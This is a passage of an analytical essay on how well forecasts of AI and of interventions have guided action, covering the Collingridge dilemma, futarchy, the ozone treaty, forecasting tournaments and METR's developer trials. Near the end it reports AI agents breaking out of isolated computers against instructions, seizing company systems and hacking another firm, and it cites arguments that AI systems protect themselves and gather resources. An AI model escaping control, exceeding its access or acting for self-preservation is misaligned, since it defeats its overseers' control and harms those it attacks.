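The word "reliably" matters in the first premise, because people sometimes do good by luck. The second premise is easier to attack. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid's path uses the same laws of motion to calculate how hard a push would divert it, so her forecast comes with much of the knowledge she needs to act. Some AI forecasts are a bit like this. Someone who expects rapid progress because companies are buying huge numbers of chips also has a reason to think that fewer chips would slow it down. But a forecaster who extends a line of benchmark scores can be right without knowing why scores keep rising or what would change the trend. Even a forecaster who knows that fewer chips would slow progress hasn't shown that slower progress would be better.

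Steering does need some foresight, though. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that making an AI system safe requires predicting whether its behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes, and that such prediction may be impossible for very intelligent systems. They reason that no mind can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought it through. If a simple method could predict an AI's decisions, the AI could use it on itself and skip the thinking. But as stated, the argument rules out only certain prediction, which engineers don't need to make aircraft safe.

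In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni uses a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä to separate the ways an intervention can go wrong. He calls an intervention robust if the case for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as an undiscovered consideration that would reverse the judgement. An intervention is outcome-robust if moving its target in the intended direction would be good overall. It is implementation-robust if it would move the target that way without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

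DiGiovanni's example of a failure of outcome robustness is about space colonisation. He thinks it is unclear whether it would be better for humans to colonise space than for misaligned AI to do so, because each category covers so many different futures. Many people would assume that the human outcome is better. His example of a failure of implementation robustness is safety work, which could make AI companies complacent and so make an AI takeover more likely, or could reduce that danger but raise the risk of a war between great powers.

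Outcome robustness thus corresponds to knowing which outcome is better, while implementation robustness covers both knowing what affects that outcome and having limited side effects. The framework leaves out power because it assumes someone can carry out the intervention. DiGiovanni warns that people easily check one kind of robustness and forget the other. A campaigner may have thought hard about how bad an AI takeover would be but much less about whether her campaign makes one less likely.

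### The Collingridge dilemma

People also tend to recognize the need to change a technology only after it has become hard to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson explains that this happens because a young technology keeps changing and its effects only show up when many people use it. By then, companies and customers depend on it and will fight to keep it.

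Parson also checked the dilemma against the decades since 1980 and found it less disabling than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory, for example, may emit a pollutant that regulators already know how to limit and whose spread they understand. Parson judges that even nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, has a good safety record. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson attributes nuclear power's record partly to layers of backup systems, and partly to the small number of sites and the competence of their operators.

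Frontier AI also depends on a small number of sites, but it has all three features that Parson associates with badly managed risks. It could do harm through new mechanisms, much of the danger depends on how people and governments respond, and its capabilities are broad and hard to define.

The best reason to value foresight is that someone who foresees a harm early may escape the dilemma by acting while change is still easy. But she has to foresee the right details. Early writers on AI risk put a lot of effort into whether a superhuman system could escape from a sealed computer to the internet, and companies then connected their AI products to the internet themselves.

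Collingridge thought societies could respond to the dilemma by keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and stopping any one technology from becoming too entrenched. These remedies don't require anyone to know in advance which harm will occur. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect his remedies.

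### People respond to rules and predictions

A pattern in past data can disappear when someone tries to use it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this criticism, now known as the Lucas critique, of the models used to advise governments. Unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, so a government might hope to create jobs by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs vanish. The pattern depended on people's expectations, which the policy changed.

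The same could happen with AI. Suppose the companies with the most safety staff have had the fewest accidents, so a government requires every company to employ a certain number. Some may give their existing engineers new job titles. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) expects developers to split up or rebrand systems to keep them out of strict risk categories, which moves the harm elsewhere without removing it. That is plausible, though Paz argues mostly from theory and does not measure how often it happens.

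People react to danger even without a new rule. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes a mistaken forecast from the Covid pandemic, which predicted a larger difference between countries with lockdowns and countries without them. People who read about crowded hospitals, or knew someone who was ill, often stayed at home anyway. Lockdowns therefore saved fewer lives than forecast, but they also did less additional damage to the economy, so the mistake did not clearly count for or against them. A reader of the essay calls this error "sleepwalk bias", the assumption that people will carry on as normal while a disaster approaches.

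A published forecast can also change what it predicts. A rumour that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. Similarly, if American officials hear that China is about to build superintelligence, they may speed up their own work, and China may respond by doing the same. A warning can also turn out false because it persuaded people to prevent the harm. Publishing a forecast is therefore an intervention, even if the forecaster doesn't mean it to be, and whether it will help or harm is as uncertain as for any other intervention.

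### Feedback

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen describe AI and the society around it as a complex system, in which many parts interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to work out from the parts. A large change can have almost no effect, and a small one can have a huge effect. For example, a power cut can bring down the internet, and the internet outage can then cause more power cuts.

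If a new AI safety tool catches most of a model's errors, the model becomes more useful. The company could then sell more of it and spend the money on training a more capable successor, whose errors may be harder to catch. Whether the tool makes the world safer depends on how strong each of these effects is, and even a perfect forecast of next year's AI capabilities would not reveal that.

AI capabilities are easier to predict in aggregate than individually. Kolt and colleagues note that a model's average error in training falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, to remain too difficult for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 soon solved more than 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%.

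None of this proves that intervention is hopeless, and Kolt and his co-authors think it can even strengthen the case for acting early. Closing a border, for example, works best before a virus has spread, which is also when governments know least about it. The researchers want regulators who can act quickly and on a large scale, and who revise their rules as they learn. But acting early can still make things worse, and then a government's ability to undo a rule matters as much as its speed.

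### Rain dances and umbrellas

Some decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, contrasts an official deciding whether to do a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second only needs to know whether it will rain, because the effect of using an umbrella is already known.

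Foresight can be useful even to people who cannot change the course of AI. If a forecaster warns software companies that AI will soon find security flaws much faster, the companies can start repairing their products now. A worker who expects AI to take over most of her job can save money or learn another trade.

But an umbrella is a special case, since its benefit is well known and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Repairing software is similar. Starting a careful AI company is more like the rain dance, because its value depends on whether it changes what other companies do. Many kinds of preparation fall in between. For example, if a government stockpiles chips in case of a crisis, its rivals may think it is preparing for an AI race.

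### Can conditional forecasts guide action?

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use betting markets to choose policies. Some traders would bet on how things would turn out if a policy passed, and others on how things would turn out if it didn't. The government would then pick the option that traders expected to turn out better, and bets on the other option would be cancelled.

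The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prediction markets produce forecasts of what will happen if a decision is made, when choosing well requires an estimate of the decision's effect. Suppose traders think that a company would do slightly better with a new chief executive, but also suspect that the board would fire the current one only if it wanted to hurt him, even at the company's expense. They will bet on a lower share price if he is fired, although they think that firing him would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a political example in which Kim Jong-Un staying in power in North Korea makes both Hillary Clinton's election and a nuclear attack more likely. The market would then give a higher probability of an attack if she is elected, even though her election does nothing to cause one.

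Promising to follow the market does not solve the problem. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organisers will flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. A trader should pay more for B, although A is slightly more likely to land heads. If other traders discover which kind of coin B is, she will either win because it always lands heads or get her money back because its price falls.

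One reader replied that this incentive weakens once a bid is large enough to affect which coin gets flipped. Hanson answered that prices will settle on whichever estimate wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should use that estimate. Dynomight asked him to state the assumptions under which that estimate would equal the action's effect, and they did not resolve their disagreement.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a rule that chooses by lottery, giving better odds to options with better forecasts. This gives forecasters a reason to report their real beliefs, at least if they think only about the current round, and keeps hidden motives from influencing the choice. The rule might suit a company testing advertisements, but a parliament is unlikely to let a lottery decide whether to sign an AI treaty, and it would have only one treaty to decide on.

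Conditional forecasts are still worth having, and Dynomight wants more of them. Like other observational statistics, they can guide action when people understand why two things are correlated. For a proposed AI law, that means asking who would pass it, under what circumstances, and whether those circumstances would themselves affect the risk.

### What the ozone treaty had going for it

The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of foresight leading to control. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the treaty two years later. Countries have since phased out nearly all the chemicals it covers, and the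 ozone layer is slowly recovering.

So people can foresee a global danger and act in time. But the governments that did so had much more than a forecast:

| What steering needs | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which outcome is better | Nobody wanted a thinner ozone layer | People disagree about how fast AI should advance and who should control it |
| Knowing what moves it | Chemists could test the mechanism in the laboratory and in the air | Researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and what would prevent it |
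| Power to move it | A few companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes | A few companies make the best chips and models, but have no substitute to sell |
| Limited side effects | Some substitutes proved to be strong greenhouse gases, which a 2016 amendment now restricts | A slowdown could hand the lead to a less careful rival |

AI resembles the ozone case in that the danger is global, scientists gave early warning, and production is concentrated enough for governments to find the main producers. But AI companies and governments change their plans as people negotiate and change the rules, whereas chlorine destroys ozone in the same way under any treaty.

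The ozone treaty was also easier to police than an AI treaty would be. When factories in eastern China began making a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists discovered this by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, and emissions then fell. Data centres give off heat, but an inspector can't tell from it what the chips are computing. If researchers found a dependable way to check, an AI treaty would be easier to police, but people would still disagree about what it should aim for.

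### Looking ahead within a limited horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends a restrained kind of foresight that he calls anticipatory ethics. It involves identifying a technology's ethical problems before they occur and using that knowledge to shape the technology. He thinks this is most useful when a technology is advancing quickly, can come into wide use soon after its discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and gives people ways to influence it in advance.

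Lazar restricts foresight to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about today's AI and institutions. Within it, they should look for particular features that make good or bad outcomes more likely, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users will enter an economy in which a few large platforms already have a lot of power, so the agents will tend to concentrate that power further. This tendency suggests what designers and regulators should work on, but it doesn't mean the platforms will inevitably win.

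Lazar's example of success is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that carelessly built decision systems would be biased against minorities, and he credits their warnings with making the harm smaller than one might have feared. He may well be right, but the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the original fears were exaggerated, and he has no comparison group to distinguish the two explanations.

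He tentatively thinks transformative AI falls within the horizon too. He expects it to resemble current systems and to come from the same companies, in a world whose main institutions still look familiar. If so, research on today's models and pressure on today's companies could be useful. If transformative AI turns out very different, or the world changes a lot before it arrives, he accepts that his approach won't work.

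Lazar's method is sensible for finding out what might change an outcome. It is less helpful for adding up an intervention's effects, because he deliberately avoids overall predictions. For example, a rule against platform-controlled agents might spread power more widely but also make dangerous agents harder to monitor. Someone using anticipatory ethics could identify both effects without learning which is larger.

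### Is the course already fixed?

Lazar distinguishes his approach from technological determinism, which he describes as the belief that one can reliably predict a technology's overall effects just from its internal properties. He thinks much of the theory of extinction risk from AI makes this mistake by assuming that superintelligence would kill everyone whatever kind of world it entered. Many of the people he has in mind are determinists only about what happens once superintelligence exists. They campaign for a halt because they think people can still decide whether to build it.

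According to a stronger kind of determinism, technology follows a fixed course that nobody can change. Its supporters can point to competition, which makes companies unwilling to stop alone. If everyone were equally constrained, knowing what was coming would be useless because nobody would have the power to change it.

But competition limits a single company much more than a government or group of governments. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's best models away from every user for weeks. Neighbouring countries with access to the same physics have also taken very different courses on nuclear power. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

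Strategic humility and determinism are easy to confuse because both cast doubt on plans to steer AI, but they have almost opposite implications for how careful people should be. If the course of AI were fixed, a badly chosen intervention would waste money but do no other harm. Governments and companies can change the course, so they need to worry about changing it for the worse.

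## How accurate forecasts of AI and of interventions have been

If people can change the course of AI for the worse, it matters how well they can predict whether a change will help or harm. Forecasts about AI itself can be checked reasonably well, because much of what forecasters predicted from 2021 onwards has since happened or failed to happen. There is much less evidence on forecasts of interventions' effects, and most of it comes from experiments on programmers, gym members and recipients of government letters.

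### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Suppose someone gives an event the probability *q*. Let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her score on that question is

(*q* − *o*)²

and her overall score is the average across all her questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time gets 0.25.

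In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2022, a group of experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and a group of practised forecasters 2.3%.

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84  
Practised forecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Both groups scored much worse than someone who always says 50%. The scoring penalises a very confident forecast heavily if it is wrong, but rewards it only slightly more than a less confident one if it is right. The practised forecasters lost by 0.12. If AI had fallen short, they would have scored about 0.0005 and the other group about 0.007, so they would have won by less than 0.01.

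The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but says *q*, the score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. She can only hurt herself by exaggerating or by hedging.

Some questions are harder than others, so a Brier score means little until one compares it with other people's scores on the same questions. A Brier score also requires a known outcome. Estimates of an intervention's effect usually lack one, because they compare the world with the intervention to the world without it, and only one of those happens. The main exception is a randomised trial, where researchers can compare the forecast with the measured difference between two groups. The best evidence on effect estimates therefore comes from trials, though few of those trials involve AI.

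### The tournament of 2022

The two groups in the Olympiad example took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters". The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators coined that word for the most accurate 2% of people in an earlier series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

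Participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams, and FRI rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. It could not wait until 2100 to reward the long-range forecasts, so it paid for those according to how well people predicted other participants' answers.

The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 12%, while the superforecasters' was 2.13%. For extinction, which FRI defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Only about 30 of the experts were AI experts, so their medians are based on a small sample.

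Months of paid argument barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no result would come soon enough to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme long-run forecasts but fairly ordinary short-run ones. The two sides therefore mostly expected the same things to happen first, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

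There are other reasons to treat the long-range forecasts as uncertain. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader noted in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* that 51% of the experts dropped out. Another reader noted that in a separate FRI survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage. An FRI employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this, which is plausible, but nobody had tested it on them.

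The short-range questions are more informative. FRI has scored the first 38 of 172, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
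| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on every test, and superforecasters did so by more. But they were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply conservative about all technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable power to be much cheaper than it turned out to be.

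The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI's progress, but that does not show they are more likely to be right about AI's dangers. FRI found that people who did well on short-range questions were no more or less worried about the long run than people who did badly. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical participant did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median forecast of the whole crowd was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula either.

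An earlier contest produced similar errors. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores, including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept guessing too low.

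### The expert panel

FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Few of the panel's forecasts have reached their target dates, but some already look too low.

In April 2026 FRI asked experts and superforecasters to forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The best figure was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress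 the panel had expected over about eight months came in under three weeks.

Members have been revising their views upward. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 of them gave nine months apart. They rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The typical member still changed little, and the median expert expected artificial general intelligence only around 2050, if it came this century.

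In late summer 2025, FRI asked the panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

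The 10% may still count as a good forecast. The question was whether the Clay Institute recognised the solution, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he put the chance by 2027 at only 2% because of this rule, but the chance by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median. Whether the second forecast proves correct depends partly on the institute, whose president told the BBC that its rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

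Forecasts without that technicality were too low. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that after AI solved one, superforecasters put the chance of another being solved before the year ended at 10%.

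### Grading AI 2027

The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. In February 2026, its team checked the predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concludes that real progress was 58–66% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but the team thought this figure was a worse guide.

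In one miss, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but progress was slower. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents to a survey of 2025 forecasts also overestimated progress on this test. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected slower growth in computing power and staff, so it moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

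Events have moved at two-thirds of the pace the scenario predicted. It still got a good deal right, especially for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction. But the grading was a self-assessment and covered only the first and least dramatic part. It also predates the mathematical results of 2026 and the acceleration that METR reported in November, so the two-thirds figure may have risen since.

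Other scorecards grade predictions that were made without probabilities. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as unsettled and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Predictions without probabilities can't receive a Brier score, so this 48% hit rate might reflect poor judgement or a preference for bold predictions.

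### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters in tournaments and panels have mostly underestimated AI, particularly in mathematics and on written tests. The main overestimates were about software engineering in 2025 and came partly from people who expected AI to transform the world very soon.

The four misses in the table above may be less of a pattern than they seem. Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting researchers think AI's abilities rise together, so a forecaster who is too low on one test will be too low on most of them. In that case, the four misses are closer to a single mistake, and a well-calibrated forecaster makes a mistake of that size now and then. Other researchers think AI really is unusual. Superforecasters generally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works well for elections but may work badly for a technology that improves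 steadily as companies spend more on it. The first explanation gets harder to believe with each year that forecasters miss in the same direction, as they have for about five years.

None of these results is direct evidence about whether a treaty or a safety company would help. As argued in the last section, someone can predict test scores by extrapolating a trend without knowing what would change it.

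### Programmers who thought they were faster

The clearest case of predicting an effect in the wrong direction comes from AI itself. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers were 19% slower when they could (*AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, 2026).

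Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Among the outside specialists METR asked, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. In the trial, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

After doing tasks both with and without AI, the developers still wrongly believed that it had made them about 20% faster. People who feel sure that a programme they run is working could be similarly mistaken, and they usually have no trial results to check their belief against.

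The trial was small and provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code. Its result also soon became dated. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Tasks went about 6% faster with AI overall this time. METR (2026) explains that this is probably an underestimate, since the people who refused were likely to be those whom AI helped most. METR thinks the true benefit had grown by early 2026 but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

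So the forecasters were wrong about the direction of the effect in early 2025 but may have been right about the following year. An effect estimate describes a particular time and setting, and someone who concluded from the first trial that AI slows programmers down would soon have been wrong too.

The median respondent to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents also said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, one of the months in which the trial measured a slowdown. They may be right, because the survey asked different people a different question. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

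The original result did improve at least one forecast. The AI Futures Project admits in a comment that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI helped programmers in early 2025 because the trial had not yet come out.

### Gyms, government letters and typing

Behavioural scientists have tested effect estimates on a much larger scale. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tried 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes measurably increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The most effective one gave people points worth a few cents for returning after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

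Milkman's team then asked behavioural scientists, practitioners and members of the public to predict the results. Their predictions had essentially no correlation with how well the programmes did, and the predicted effects were on average about nine times too large. The lack of correlation may be partly due to noise, because with roughly a thousand people in each programme, the measured ranking is itself uncertain. Noise doesn't explain the overestimate, because measurement errors should roughly cancel out across 54 programmes.

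Published research can mislead forecasters too. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, in *RCTs to Scale* (2022), studied "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter reminding people to pay a fine. They collected all 126 trials that two large American nudge units had run for governments, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials from academic journals.

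An official who relied on the journals would therefore have expected effects about six times too large. DellaVigna and Linos attribute around 70% of the gap to selective publication, since journals prefer striking results and small studies produce more of them by luck. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess what the nudge units had found, most guessed too high, but people who worked in nudge units were almost exactly right on average. These staff had seen the results of many such trials, including disappointing ones that never appeared in a journal.

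Experts can also do well without that kind of practice. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Devin Pope had nearly 10,000 online workers score points by alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes, under various incentives. Workers without a bonus averaged 1,521 points, and those who got a cent for every 100 points averaged 2,029. The researchers told 208 academic experts the results of three versions and asked them to predict the results of 15 others, which used charity donations, social comparisons and other motives. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts' forecasts. Professors did no better than junior researchers. Non-experts were about as good as the experts at ranking the versions, but worse at predicting the scores.

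The three known results probably helped a lot, because an expert who knows how much people do for no pay, for one cent and for ten cents can place the effects of most other incentives somewhere in between. Someone estimating the effect of a pause on AI has no such reference points.

### Forecasts about AI policies

A forecast that depends on a policy is hard to score. Suppose someone says that a catastrophe has a 10% chance if a law passes and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Once parliament has voted, only the forecast for the option it chose can receive a Brier score. The five-point difference, which lawmakers wanted to know, can't be scored because nobody observes what would have happened under the other option. Ten laws that might each pass or fail have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, only one of which can occur.

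We learn little even from the forecast that can still be scored when the event is rare. If the law passes and no catastrophe follows, the 10% forecast scores 0.01 and a rival's 5% forecast scores 0.0025. We would need a great many similar laws in similar worlds to tell which forecaster understood the danger better, and if the forecast was about extinction and extinction happened, no one would be left to score it.

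The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made some conditional forecasts about AI, but those on catastrophe are conditional on how fast AI improves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Progress might be slow because current methods stop working or because a war cuts off the supply of chips. A deliberate slowdown would differ from both, so the eight-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down.

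A policy question in the same survey shows how much wording can matter. Experts saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American order against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count because the models had already been released.

To get around the scoring problem, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers to questions about how much a safety measure would help, as the tournament did for questions about 2100. This makes people take opposing views seriously, but it can also reward fitting in. Superforecasters did better than experts at this in 2022 only because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who have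 spent a lot of time talking to each other.

AI systems may eventually help. By November 2026 the best of them equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the leading general model, GPT-4.5, was still behind superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. But when FRI tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones.

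FRI is using Freeciv, a free strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can forecast the effects of decisions at all. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes, which they can't do with real history. An AI that failed this test would be a poor adviser on treaties, but success would show only that it understands a game with fixed rules.

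### How far the small trials carry over

Most estimates of what an AI strategy would do are therefore untested. They may be accurate, but a strategist's confidence in them is no evidence of that, and neither is a good record of forecasting AI progress.

People overestimated the benefits of the gym programmes by a factor of nine, but that is not a good reason to divide the expected benefit of Plan A by nine. The gym programmes were minor variations on one another, and most minor variations do little. Some AI interventions are much bigger. If a government shut half of the world's advanced chip factories, AI companies would certainly train fewer large models, and experts could predict the direction of that effect without a trial. It is harder to predict whether training fewer large models would make the world safer.

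In most other respects, the trials should have been easier to predict. Their results came within weeks, on outcomes researchers could count, and forecasters did not have to consider how rivals would change their plans in response. Experts who struggle under those conditions are unlikely to do better with a treaty, except where an effect is large and direct. METR's trial is the most worrying precedent because its forecasters knew the technology well and still got the direction of the effect wrong. But it is one small trial, and trials with surprising results attract more attention than those that confirm expectations.

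The staff of the nudge units were probably accurate because they got repeated feedback. People who work on AI policy could get some of this feedback by forecasting the early steps in a theory of change, such as whether companies that have to publish their safety tests then run more of them. They could check their forecasts by comparing states that adopt such a rule with states that don't, and record how often they were right. They would still have to guess whether more tests lead to fewer catastrophes.

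## What the early AI safety movement foresaw and what its actions did

The people who first worried about transformative AI have spent about twenty years guessing how to influence it. They saw the danger when hardly anyone else did, and some of them went on to found or lead the companies that now build the technology. They still have not managed to steer it, so foreseeing advanced AI does not seem to be enough.

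The movement grew up in the 2000s on mailing lists and blogs, largely around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and started the forum LessWrong. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom joined, and later many effective altruists. They disagreed about a great deal, but many shared a plan, which *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes as advancing alignment research faster than capabilities research. That history of the field, by Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in detail that the plan backfired.

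### What the early writers got right

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their isolated computers, against their instructions. They took over parts of the company's systems, got onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Luke Muehlhauser thought this looked a lot like what the early AI safety movement had long predicted, so he asked Anthropic's Claude to read four texts from before 2015 and judge how prescient they were.

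Two of the texts were a paper on AI and global risk that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser's summary of Claude's verdict on both was that they got the shape of the problem mostly right and the shape of the technology mostly wrong. In the third, from 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. Researchers have since seen some of this behaviour in systems quite unlike the ones he had in mind. The last text was a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Claude mainly concluded that Yudkowsky had been both the most wrong and the most prescient participant.

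This is fairly weak evidence. Muehlhauser asked a neutral question and told Claude to check its own work for errors, but he did not vet the answers. He also picked the texts, and Claude was grading a conversation that included the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

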